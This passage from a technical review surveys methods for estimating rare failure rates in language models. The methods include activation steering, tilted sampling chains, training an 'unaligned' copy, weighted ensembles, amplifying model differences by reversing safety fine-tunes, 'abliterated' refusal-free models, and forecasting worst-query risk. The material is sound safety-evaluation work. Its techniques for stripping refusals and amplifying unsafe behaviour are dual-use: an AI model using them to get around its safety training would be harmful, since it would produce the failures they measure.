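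The result is the fixed-prompt failure rate, $p(x)$. A population rate would require repeating the work on many randomly drawn prompts and averaging.

### Steering the model towards failure

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by showing that testing one response per request can miss many failures. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always picked the most likely token. When they randomly sampled 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Some of these could be grading errors, since a grader that wrongly flags one response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests even if every response were harmless. But the same grader flagged at least one response for only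 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its false-positive rate is probably below one in 10,000.

The proposal distribution is the same model with activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activations in a fixed direction as it writes. The direction comes from comparing average activations on two sets of examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. Stronger steering produces more failures but makes the importance weights more uneven.

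Two other settings keep the proposal close to the original model. One mixes the two models' probabilities at every token. This limits the weights less tightly than Hesterberg's defensive mixture, which chooses between the models once per output. With an equal mixture, Hesterberg's version limits the weight of the whole output to 2, while mixing at every token limits each token's factor to 2, so the limit for a 50-token output is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. The other setting switches to the original model after a set number of tokens. Every later token then contributes a factor of exactly 1, so the weight of a 400-token response might depend on only its first 20 tokens. This works best if the opening mostly determines whether the response is harmful.

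To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues did a pilot run, generating responses to 10% of the requests with randomly chosen settings. They then used the cross-entropy method to find the combination that best fitted the weighted failures, and used that combination for every request. This procedure needs some failures in the pilot run, which may be hard to get if failures are very rare.

With 1,000 responses per request, the estimates mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000. They also tested two models for flattery and made-up facts, with 20 leading questions for each behavior. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and the advantage was larger for flattery, which was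 rarer.

The direct counts are a poor check on the lowest rates. One failure in 10,000 responses is compatible with a true rate from about 2.5 to 560 in a million. The comparison also leaves out requests with no failures in the direct sample, which biases the remaining direct estimates upwards. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of showing a failure in 10,000 responses, and if it does, the direct estimate is at least ten times too high. An importance-sampling estimate that falls below the direct estimate may therefore be more accurate.

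The same study found that the failure rate for one prompt can be a poor guide to the rate for other wordings of the same request. Another language model, Grok-3, reworded each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with one of the rewordings. The lower figure is far below anything the direct counts could confirm, but a separate test on 100 requests confirmed that wording has a large effect. Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary responses to each version, and Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimates.

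### Tilting whole outputs

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, do not need a second model. They give each whole output a score $s(y)$ that rises towards the failure, and sample from

$$p_\lambda(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the distribution tilts towards high scores, and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as the proposal in Wu and Hilton's MHIS, but it applies to outputs instead of prompts. Dorman and colleagues also sample it with a Markov chain, of a kind that originated in the simulation of physical systems:

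1. Cut the current output at a random point.
2. Have the original model write a new ending.
3. If the score changes from $s$ to $s'$, accept the new output with probability $\min(1,e^{\lambda(s'-s)})$. Otherwise keep the old one.

With $\lambda=2$, an ending that lowers the score by 1 has a 13.5% chance of being accepted. Because the original model generates the new endings, its token probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, so the evaluator does not need access to them.

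One value of $\lambda$ isn't enough. A strongly tilted chain shows how common extreme scores are compared with one another, but not compared with ordinary outputs. Dorman and colleagues therefore increase the tilt in ten steps and add some untilted samples, for which $Z$ is exactly 1. Neighbouring samples overlap in their scores, which makes it possible to estimate all the unknown values of $Z$ together. If a share $a_k$ of the samples has tilt $\lambda_k$, the weight of an output is

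$$w(y)=\frac{1}{\sum_k a_k\,e^{\lambda_k s(y)}/Z(\lambda_k)}.$$

Their main example uses TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and asks how often it writes something very hard to read. The score is a standard readability index,

$$4.71\times\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}}+0.5\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-21.43,$$

on which 14 corresponds to a university student. Each output continues a story about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. The researchers compared 4.2 million direct samples with a set of chains that generated about as many tokens. The direct samples contained few or no outputs with the most extreme scores, while the chains could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller.

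The chains also found a kind of failure that an evaluator might not have thought to look for. Many of the least readable stories repeated one syllable. For example, one character's name contained "ru" dozens of times. The index treats such a name as one very long word. The model gives these outputs a fairly high probability.

Because successive outputs in a chain are similar, Dorman and colleagues resample whole chains at random 100 times, repeat the calculation each time, and use the spread of results as a 96% interval. They discard the first tenth of each chain and any samples for which a standard test shows that the chains disagree.

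They also checked whether the chains were long enough by comparing the full results with those from the first half of each run. In the extreme tails, some estimates changed by nearly their own size, so those estimates probably have the right order of magnitude but not much more precision.

### Training a proposal in rounds

Yang and colleagues use a modified copy of the model as the proposal. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the copy in rounds until it produces the event often:

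1. Draw a batch of outputs from the current copy and calculate their weights.
2. Adjust the copy to increase a surrogate, a smooth signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, while penalising any move away from the original model.
3. Make the penalty stronger if a few outputs have most of the total weight, and weaker if the weights are fairly even.
4. After the last round, stop changing the copy, draw fresh outputs from it and reweight them.

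If the event is the appearance of a particular token, the surrogate is the average log-probability that the copy gives that token. Training therefore works even if none of the early outputs contains the token.

The choice of surrogate largely determines coverage. Suppose the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. A surrogate that favours every delete command will also favour attempts without the permissions, which wastes some samples. A surrogate that favours only one command is much worse, because the copy may stop deleting data with other commands, and the estimate will then omit those deletions.

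The penalty can stop the copy from concentrating on the first few outputs that work, but it can't fix a surrogate that leaves out part of the event. Yang and colleagues penalise the KL divergence of the copy from the original, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which depends mainly on outputs that the copy produces often. The chi-square divergence from the variance formula is a more obvious penalty, but its largest contributions come from outputs that the copy almost never produces, so a batch can make it look small when coverage is worst. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the KL penalty gave much more even weights.

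Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with two models, GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2. In most of the events, one chosen token had to appear within 10, 30 or 50 tokens. For these, they could calculate accurate reference rates from ordinary outputs by adding up the probability, at each position, that the token would appear there for the first time. Every output contributes to this sum, even if the token never appears in it. An evaluator who is looking for a single-token failure can use the same calculation instead of importance sampling.

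The table shows how many outputs from GPT-2 Small it took for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true rate. The last column also accounts for training.

| Event | Rate | Direct sampling | Iterative Unalignment | Reduction in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and" in that order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
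| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| One token within 50 tokens | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |

For the common event in the top row, training made the method use about 60 times as much compute as direct sampling. Based on these figures, training one proposal for 10-token outputs takes as much compute as generating about 68,000 ordinary outputs. Direct sampling meets the factor-of-ten standard with about $3/P$ outputs, since it only has to find one failure. At this level of accuracy, the method therefore saves compute when the rate is below about 1 in 23,000.

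Allowing the three words in any order made the event more common but harder to estimate, because the copy had to learn every ordering. Single tokens also took more samples to estimate with Gemma-2 than with GPT-2, but still only 1,445, compared with 135 million for direct sampling.

This is strong evidence that importance sampling can work at rates as low as one in a billion, but the test conditions were favourable. The outputs were short, the surrogates closely matched the events, and the researchers didn't test harmful behaviour that would need a complex grader. Their standard also excludes the worst 5% of estimates, which could include very large overestimates. They chose it because, with a practical number of repetitions, average squared error was too unstable to compare methods.

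Yang and colleagues also tried Dorman and colleagues' method on some of these events. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000. One reason is that changing only the ending of an output makes it hard to reach an isolated group of failures. The chains were also limited to the compute needed for roughly 100,000 ordinary outputs (1.38 times that of one Iterative Unalignment estimate). Dorman and colleagues had used about 8 million, so longer chains might have done better.

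### Moving effort among partial outputs

Researchers can also sample only from the original model and spend more of the budget on outputs that have started to look dangerous. Stephen Zhao and colleagues developed a forerunner of this approach, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, in 2024. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a set of partial outputs and repeatedly copies the promising ones. The "twist" is a learned function that estimates how promising each one is. Yang and colleagues point out that learning this function for a yes-or-no failure requires examples of the failure.

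*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this training. The method starts a fixed number of outputs with equal weights that add up to 1. The original model extends each output by a few tokens, and the algorithm then sorts the partial outputs into groups by how likely they seem to fail. Within each group, it draws a new set of outputs at random, in proportion to weight, and divides the group's total weight equally among them. This adds copies with smaller weights to small groups that seem likely to fail (splitting) and removes outputs from large groups that seem unlikely to fail, giving the remaining ones more weight (merging).

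Suppose there are eight partial outputs, and the algorithm always assigns four to each of two groups. At the first checkpoint, six look harmless and two look suspicious. By the second checkpoint, two of the four in the suspicious group now look harmless.

| Stage | Harmless group | Suspicious group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint, before | 6 × 0.125 = 0.75 | 2 × 0.125 = 0.25 | 1 |
| First checkpoint, after | 4 × 0.1875 = 0.75 | 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 | 1 |
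| Second checkpoint, before | 4 × 0.1875 + 2 × 0.0625 = 0.875 | 2 × 0.0625 = 0.125 | 1 |
| Second checkpoint, after | 4 × 0.21875 = 0.875 | 4 × 0.03125 = 0.125 | 1 |

If one of the four suspicious outputs ends in a failure and no other output does, the estimated failure rate is that output's weight, 0.03125, or about 3%. With eight direct samples, the smallest estimate above zero would be 12.5%.

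Each partial output also keeps its own weight on average. If an output has weight $w$ in a group with total weight $W$, and the algorithm makes $n$ draws, the expected number of copies is $nw/W$. Each copy has weight $W/n$, so the expected total is

$$\frac{nw}{W}\times\frac{W}{n}=w.$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, though poorly chosen groups make it noisier. For example, a failure that begins in the harmless group above would have a weight of 0.21875, seven times the weight of one from the suspicious group.

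It is hard to recognise early which outputs are likely to end in failure. The failure score is often uninformative after only a few tokens, so Liu and colleagues first group outputs by the model's internal activations and switch to the score later. They tested this on toxic endings to a children's story, using another small TinyStories model and 14,336 samples per estimate. A direct sample of about a million outputs gave a reference rate of 12.4 per million. That sample contained only about 13 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be from 7 to 21 per million.

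| Method | Average estimate, per million | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 13.7 | 43.1 |
| Angell and colleagues' steering | 16.7 | 37.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 18.6 | 47.9 |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 12.9 | 20.0 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 21.4 | 70.0 |

Direct sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of about 29 per million. On this prompt, only grouping by activations was more precise, and it reduced the number of samples needed by only about half. The row shows one of the better choices of activations, and another choice gave almost no improvement. But the method returned an estimate of zero in only about 3% of runs, compared with an expected 84% for direct sampling.

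Liu and colleagues also report better results than the steering method on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, but this comparison is less convincing. Two of the three reference rates they tabulate are between 2% and 4%, where 1,024 direct samples would have been about as precise as Weighted Ensemble, or more precise. In both of those cases, the steered model also produced harmful responses less often than the original model. Successful steering should make them more frequent, so the test probably doesn't show the steering method at its best.

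The strongest result comes from changing the definition of failure after sampling. Liu and colleagues collected samples for one toxicity threshold on another story, then reused them with a lower threshold, at which the true rate was about 289 per million. A Weighted Ensemble run estimated 285, while the steering method estimated 121 and twisted sequential Monte Carlo 113. A proposal that targets one kind of failure may rarely produce the outputs that a broader definition adds. Weighted Ensemble still samples these outputs from the original model, although it spends no extra effort on them if its groups don't separate them from other outputs.

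### How the four methods compare

| | Access needed | Preparation | Rarest rate checked | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights, to steer activations | Examples and a pilot run, no training | About 1 in 10,000 in their own tests | Too low if steering misses a kind of failure |
| Dorman and colleagues | Ability to continue a partial output | None, but long chains and a graded score | About 1 in 100,000, in Yang and colleagues' test | Chains fail to reach isolated failures |
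| Iterative Unalignment | Model weights, to train a copy | 38,400 outputs plus training, for each single-token event | About 1 in a billion | Too low if the copy produces a narrow set of failures |
| Weighted Ensemble | Ability to continue a partial output, and activations for the best groups | No training, but a way to group partial outputs | About 1 in 80,000, from 13 failures | Wide variation between runs |

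The lowest rate a study can check depends partly on the kind of event. Yang and colleagues could check such low rates because they could calculate a token's probability without sampling. For harmful responses, the only independent check is to count failures in a large direct sample.

The number of outputs required also matters more when the evaluator has many prompts. Training a separate Iterative Unalignment proposal for each of 1,000 prompts would take about 38 million outputs before estimation began. Angell and colleagues used one set of steering settings for all 313 requests, with 1,000 outputs per request. But the same settings may work well on some prompts and miss failures on others, so a few prompts need larger direct samples as a check.

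## Extrapolating from a model altered to fail more often

Reweighting misses any kind of failure that the altered model rarely produces. Extrapolation instead uses a series of altered models that fail more and more often. The evaluator measures the failure rate where failures are common and extends the trend back to the deployed model. This needs no importance weights, but the estimate depends on the trend continuing through a range where the evaluator has no measurements.

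### Mixing the logits of two models

The series comes from two versions of one model, such as the versions before and after safety training. Call the safer version $N$ and the less safe one $M$. If $h$ is the text so far, the mixed model gives the next token $u$ the probability

$$p_\alpha(u\mid h)=\frac{1}{Z_\alpha(h)}\;p_M(u\mid h)\left(\frac{p_M(u\mid h)}{p_N(u\mid h)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $Z_\alpha(h)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of logits, this adds $\alpha$ times the difference between the two models to the logits of $M$. Setting $\alpha=-1$ gives $N$, and $\alpha=0$ gives $M$. Positive values go beyond $M$ and make the tokens that safety training discouraged even more likely. To generate a rollout, the evaluator runs both models at every token and draws from the mixture.

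Suppose a failure depends on a single token, which $N$ generates with probability 1 in 100,000 and $M$ with probability 1 in 10,000. Each increase of 1 in $\alpha$ then multiplies the odds of that token by 10. The failure rate is 0.1% at $\alpha=1$, 1% at 2, 9% at 3 and 50% at 4. The logarithm of the failure rate rises almost linearly at first, then flattens as the rate approaches 100%.

Researchers first used this mixing to find rare failures, not to estimate their rates. In *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), the AI company Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. About 1 in 10,000 of the model's answers to an unrelated question about a marriage were harmful. Because the training had caused the failure, the researchers exaggerated the training's effect instead of reversing it, and 1 in 30 answers became harmful. Goodfire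 warns that the amplified rate overestimates how common a failure is.

A developer can usually use an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) as $M$. Without one, a prompt may be enough. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) mixes a model's ordinary probabilities with those it gives when instructed to produce the bad behaviour. In one small model, this raised the average score for encouraging self-harm from 51% to 99.5% of the maximum. The method was meant to find examples, so this result doesn't show whether failure rates follow a predictable trend as the mix changes.

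### Fitting a line through several mixtures

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimated how often Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, complies with harmful requests. Their less safe version was an "abliterated" copy, which lacks the internal direction that makes the model refuse. All their mixtures lay between the two models, so $\alpha$ ran from −1 to 0 on the scale above. (They number the same path from 1 to 0.) For each request, they did the following:

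1. Start next to the original model and move towards the abliterated one in steps of 0.05, with 10 rollouts per step, until at least half of the responses comply.
2. Go back towards the original model, with between 13 and 100 rollouts per step, until a step produces no compliant response.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to the original model.

The logarithm was roughly linear in $\alpha$ wherever the compliance rate was not close to 100%, and the fit used only rates below 50%. Pernice and Aranguri say this relation is empirical and may not hold in other settings.

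The method reportedly needs up to 30 times fewer rollouts than direct sampling, but this figure comes from a ranking test. The test used requests that the model had refused in all of 100 rollouts, taken from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It measured how well each method separated requests the model complied with at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those it always refused. The score was the AUROC, the chance that a random request from the first group gets a higher estimate than a random one from the second.

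The AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The result is good evidence that the method can pick out the requests that need more testing, but weak evidence that any particular estimate is accurate.

The stopping rule also probably makes the estimates too high. Suppose the true compliance rate at one step is 0.5%. A sample of 100 rollouts has a 61% chance of containing no compliant responses, and the fit then leaves out that step. Otherwise the measured rate is at least 1%, twice the true rate. The safer end of the line therefore tends to be too high. An evaluator can avoid this by fitting the line to the counts with a binomial model, which can include steps with no compliant responses.

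Extrapolating the line also outperformed importance sampling in the ranking test, but the importance sampling used the fully abliterated model as its proposal distribution. Angell and colleagues tune their steered proposals to keep the weights more even, so this result doesn't show how extrapolation would compare with their method.

Fitting a line has the advantage of needing only a pass or fail result for each rollout. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to whole evaluations, such as testing whether an automated red team gets any harmful answer during a long conversation.

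### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

ALE, a method from Reichherzer and colleagues, uses the same kind of mixture but estimates both the failure rate and the slope from one graded batch. Their running example is the secret-token comparison on Qwen3-8B, where the model fails by writing a plain `==` test. $N$ is the model after security fine-tuning, and $M$ is the model before it. Both rarely fail, so the amplification has to go well beyond $M$.

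Reichherzer and colleagues first drew a line by hand through four mixtures between $\alpha=3$ and $\alpha=4.5$. This took 4,096 rollouts, about 87 times fewer than the direct counts, and the line came within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct count for each model. They call the result partly luck, because the same line already failed to fit the next two mixtures above that range. ALE replaces the hand-picked points with three steps:

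1. Amplify the failure by reversing the fine-tune, using positive values of $\alpha$ in the formula above.
2. Locate a good place to measure. Generate a small ungraded sample, typically 128 rollouts, at each of a range of strengths, and use the KL divergence from $M$ to choose a strength $\alpha^*$ below the point where the curve flattens.
3. Estimate the failure rate and the slope from 1,024 fresh, graded rollouts at $\alpha^*$, then extend the line to $M$ and $N$.

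In the example, the scan chose $\alpha^*=4.5$, and 124 of the 1,024 rollouts failed, or 12.1%.

### The slope from a single batch

Finding a slope normally takes failure rates at two or more strengths. ALE needs only one because the token probabilities show how each failing output would become more or less likely if $\alpha$ changed. Let $H$ be the set of failing outputs. The failure rate is their total probability,

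$$P(\alpha)=\sum_{y\in H}p_\alpha(y).$$

The derivative of $\ln p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$, so

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha}=\sum_{y\in H}p_\alpha(y)\,G_\alpha(y),\qquad G_\alpha(y)=\frac{d\ln p_\alpha(y)}{d\alpha}.$$

The quantity $G_\alpha(y)$ is the score of output $y$. Dividing both sides by $P(\alpha)$ gives the slope of the log failure rate:

$$\frac{d\ln P}{d\alpha}=\sum_{y\in H}\frac{p_\alpha(y)}{P(\alpha)}\,G_\alpha(y).$$

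The fraction is the probability of output $y$ given that the output fails, so the right-hand side is the average score of a failure. The mean score of the failures in the batch is an estimate of this average.

Suppose there are only two failing outputs, with probabilities of 9% and 3% and scores of 2 and 1. Their average score, weighted by probability, is 1.75. If $\alpha$ rises by 0.01, the first output becomes 2% more likely and the second 1% more likely. The total failure rate goes from 12% to 12.21%, a relative increase of 1.75%, which matches the formula.

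The score is a sum over the tokens of the output:

$$G_\alpha(y)=\sum_t\left(d_t-\bar d_t\right).$$

Here $d_t=\ln(p_M/p_N)$ for the token the model wrote at position $t$, and $\bar d_t$ is the average of this log-ratio over all the tokens it could have written, weighted by their probabilities under the mixture. A failure scores high if amplification favours its tokens over the alternatives. The calculation needs no extra runs because generating the rollout already required both models' probabilities.

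With a measured failure rate $\hat P_*$ and mean score $\hat s$, the estimate at another strength $\beta$ is

$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P_*\,e^{-(\alpha^*-\beta)\hat s}.$$

In the secret-token example, the fine-tuned model is 5.5 units below $\alpha^*$. If the mean score were 1.7, the estimate would be about 1 in 100,000 for the fine-tuned model and 6 in 100,000 for the original. Over 5.5 units, an error of 0.1 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7. If the individual scores had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the slope from 124 failures would be 0.09.

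### Choosing where to measure

The same value of $\alpha$ can be a small change for one fine-tune and a large one for another. In tests on whole functions, the chosen $\alpha$ ranged from 0.33 to 7.07. Searching for $\alpha$ with graded rollouts would use up much of the grading budget, so ALE guides the search with the KL divergence of the mixture from $M$. Measuring the divergence requires only token probabilities, and every rollout contributes to the estimate, whether or not it fails.

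To relate the divergence to the failure rate, ALE assumes that amplification changes only how often the model fails. If $q$ is the failure rate of $M$, the divergence is then

$$P\ln\frac{P}{q}+(1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-q}.$$

As $P$ approaches 1, this levels off at $-\ln q$, which is 9.2 nats for a rate of 1 in 10,000. ALE finds this plateau in the scan, calculates $q$ from it, and solves the formula for $P$ at each strength, which gives a rough failure-rate curve without any grading. ALE then looks for three successive intervals over which the slope of the curve's logarithm varies by no more than 10%, and sets $\alpha^*$ at the upper end of the highest such stretch. If there isn't one, it uses looser criteria.

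The curve is too rough to be the final estimate because amplification also changes which failing programs the model writes, which adds to the divergence. An extra 2 nats at the plateau would make $q$ too low by a factor of about seven. But ALE uses only the shape of the curve, and only to decide where to spend the grading budget.

### Accuracy against direct counts

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates with direct counts on 41 failure rates. Twenty-nine were for short expressions like the secret-token comparison, and 12 were for whole functions from CWEval, a benchmark that runs tests of both functionality and security. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41, at rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

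ALE used batches of 1,024 graded rollouts. Direct sampling with the same number found no failures for 30 of 49 short-expression rates, including some with fewer reference failures. Over 32 rates, ALE's median error was a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line through four strengths with 256 graded rollouts at each.

However, all the tests used Qwen3-8B, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Each direct count had to contain at least five failures, so the comparison doesn't cover failures too rare to reach that number. The lowest counts are also imprecise. With five failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the measured rate to 2.3 times it.

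ALE reduces grading much more than generation. On the short expressions, it generated 50,200 rollouts but graded only 14,300, while reweighting with a graded pilot generated and graded 56,100. The reduction in grading matters if people grade the rollouts, but not much if a program can do it with very little compute, as one did for these expressions.

### Extrapolation against reweighting

The batch at $\alpha^*$ also gives a reweighted estimate, with the mixture as the proposal distribution. Reichherzer and colleagues calculated this estimate and a second reweighted one, for which they chose the strength using a graded pilot. The pilot followed Angell and colleagues' cross-entropy procedure but used mixtures of the two models instead of activation steering.

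The table shows each estimate divided by the direct count, for the seven rarest failures in the function tests. Coverage here is the share of directly counted failures whose program also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Failure | Direct count, per 100,000 | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting, same batch | Reweighting, graded pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption setup, later checkpoint | 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
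| YAML file loading, checkpoint 8 | 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| YAML file loading, checkpoint 9 | 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Login-token errors | 110 | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
| Encryption setup, earlier checkpoint | 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Encryption key size | 9 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Search-pattern input | 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |

The other five failures had rates between 0.4% and 3%, and all three methods estimated each rate to within a factor of 1.6. Across all 12 failures, extrapolation was closest whenever coverage was 82% or lower, and one of the reweighted estimates was closest whenever coverage was 90% or higher.

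Reweighting was least accurate on the encryption setup at the later checkpoint, where its estimate was about 77 times too low. The batch contained none of the programs that made up the direct count. Extrapolation from the same rollouts was 31% too high. At the earlier checkpoint, coverage was 90%. Both reweighted estimates there were within a factor of 1.6, while extrapolation was five times too high.

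The YAML task shows how coverage can fail. The fine-tune taught the model to load files with a safe function instead of one that can run malicious code. In every failure counted directly at checkpoints 8 and 9, the model used the safe function but didn't catch an error caused by a malicious file. Reversing the fine-tune makes the model use the unsafe function again, which is a different failure from the one that remains.

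Extrapolation's good result at checkpoint 8 may therefore be partly luck. The direct count found no unsafe loading in 50,000 rollouts, so by the rule of three the upper bound on its rate is 6 in 100,000. The extrapolated estimate was 8.6 in 100,000. If the amplified failures were mostly unsafe loading, the estimate was too high for them and matched the rate of the other kind of failure by chance. At checkpoint 9, the extrapolated estimate was too low by a factor of eight, and the reweighted estimate was worse.

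Reweighting and extrapolation also work best at different strengths. In a test on 35 rates for short expressions, all the reweighted estimates were still within a factor of three at $\alpha^*+2$. At $\alpha^*+3$, one was 283 times too low because the batch no longer contained the program that had supplied 99% of the estimate at $\alpha^*+2$. Extrapolation was much more sensitive to strength, with only 6 of the 35 estimates within a factor of three at $\alpha^*+1$. To get the best result from both methods, an evaluator may need a separate batch for each.

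### What bends the line

Measuring where failures are too common makes the extrapolated estimate too high, because the curve has started to flatten there. In the single-token example, the true rate for $N$ is 1 in 100,000. A line from $\alpha=2$, where 1% of rollouts fail, gives 1.06 in 100,000. A line from $\alpha=3$, where 9% fail, gives 2.1 in 100,000, and a line from $\alpha=4$, where half fail, gives 158 in 100,000.

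Several kinds of failure can bend the curve the other way. Suppose one kind has a rate of 1 in a million in $N$ and becomes ten times as common with each unit of $\alpha$, while another stays at 1 in 100,000 at every $\alpha$. At $\alpha=4$, the first kind occurs in 1% of rollouts, so a batch of 1,024 contains about ten failures, almost certainly all of that kind. Extrapolation then gives about 1 in a million, but the true total is 11 in a million. Reweighting the same batch gives about the same answer as extrapolation, so agreement between the two methods doesn't show that either is right.

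Reichherzer and colleagues derive a formula for the curvature:

$$\frac{d^2\ln P}{d\alpha^2}=\operatorname{Var}(G\mid\text{failure})-\mathbb{E}[V\mid\text{failure}].$$

The first term, the variance of the scores among failures, bends the curve upwards. It is large when some failures respond to amplification much more than others. The second term bends the curve downwards. In it, $V$ measures how much the log-ratio $\ln(p_M/p_N)$ varies among the possible next tokens, summed over the positions in an output. An evaluator can estimate both terms from the graded batch, but only at $\alpha^*$, and the curve may bend differently between $\alpha^*$ and the target.

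### When ALE gives no estimate

ALE gives no extrapolated estimate if more than half of the graded batch fails, if fewer than two rollouts fail, or if the mean score isn't positive. The 50% limit excluded one pair of checkpoints, on a task about web addresses, where 698 of 1,024 rollouts failed. Without the limit, the extrapolated estimate would have been 10.8 times too high for one checkpoint and 71 times too high for the other. The estimates from both reweighting methods were within 6% of the direct counts.

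Reichherzer and colleagues added the limit after they had the direct counts for this pair, so these tests don't measure how well it works on new cases. If the two excluded rates count as misses, ALE was within a factor of three on 37 of 43 rates. The limit is also loose, since the line in the single-token example is already 158 times too high when half the rollouts fail.

A stricter version accepts a scan only if it has a clear plateau and a nearly constant slope, with no fallback to looser criteria. In a separate run, it accepted 16 of 23 cases. It gave estimates for 30 of the 35 short-expression rates with at least five reference failures, and all 30 were within a factor of three. The other five would need another method.

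## Forecasting the riskiest queries at deployment scale

ALE extrapolates from an altered model back to the original, whereas Jones and colleagues leave the model unchanged and extrapolate over the number of queries, their word for prompts. They measure fixed-prompt failure rates on a small evaluation set, find how quickly the highest rates grow as the set gets larger, and use that growth to forecast the highest rates in a much larger deployment.

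A query's fixed-prompt failure rate contains information that a single output doesn't. If an evaluator samples one output for each of 1,000 queries, every output will probably be safe whether the most dangerous query fails once in 10,000 attempts or once in 10 billion. Measuring each query's failure rate distinguishes these cases, even if no output in the evaluation was a failure. The evaluator can measure these rates by repeated sampling or with the reweighting methods for single prompts.

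### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of $n$ queries, $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest fixed-prompt rate among them, $\max_i p(x_i)$.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose rate exceeds a threshold $\tau$, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one output.

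All three depend on $Q(n)$, the rate that one query in $n$ exceeds. The forecast of worst-query risk is $Q(n)$. The true maximum is random and exceeds $Q(n)$ about 63% of the time. Behaviour frequency is $1/n'$, where $Q(n')=\tau$. For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing rates at random. They use the measured rates for ordinary queries and the forecast for queries too rare for the evaluation to contain.

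### Fitting and extending the line

The forecast, which Jones and colleagues call the Gumbel-tail method, takes five steps:

1. Measure the rate $p$ for each of $m$ evaluation queries.
2. Convert each rate to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms. Higher rates have higher scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share $S$ of all queries that score above each one. For the $i$-th highest, the estimate is $i/(m+1)$.
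4. Fit a straight line, $\log S = a\psi+b$, by least squares. The slope $a$ is negative.
5. Set $S=1/n$, solve for $\psi$, and convert back to a rate.

For step 5, $\log(1/n)=a\psi+b$ gives

$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q(n)=\exp\!\left(-e^{-\psi(n)}\right).$$

The last line of the paper's derivation has $\log n-b$, which appears to be a sign error. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the formula with a plus sign in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They also inferred the estimate in step 3 from a plot, because Jones and colleagues don't state it.

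In terms of rates, the line means that

$$-\log Q(n)=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

This is a power law. Each time $n$ grows tenfold, $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose the top 1% of queries have rates of at least $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% have rates of at least $10^{-4}$. Then $-\log Q$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a reduction of one third, and the forecast repeats that reduction:

| Queries | $-\log Q(n)$ | Worst-query risk |
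|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 |

The line through the two measured points has $a=-5.68$ and $b=-19.5$. With the sign as printed, the forecast for 10,000 queries would be 0.994 instead of 0.002. An evaluator can catch this kind of mistake by checking that the formula reproduces the measured rates.

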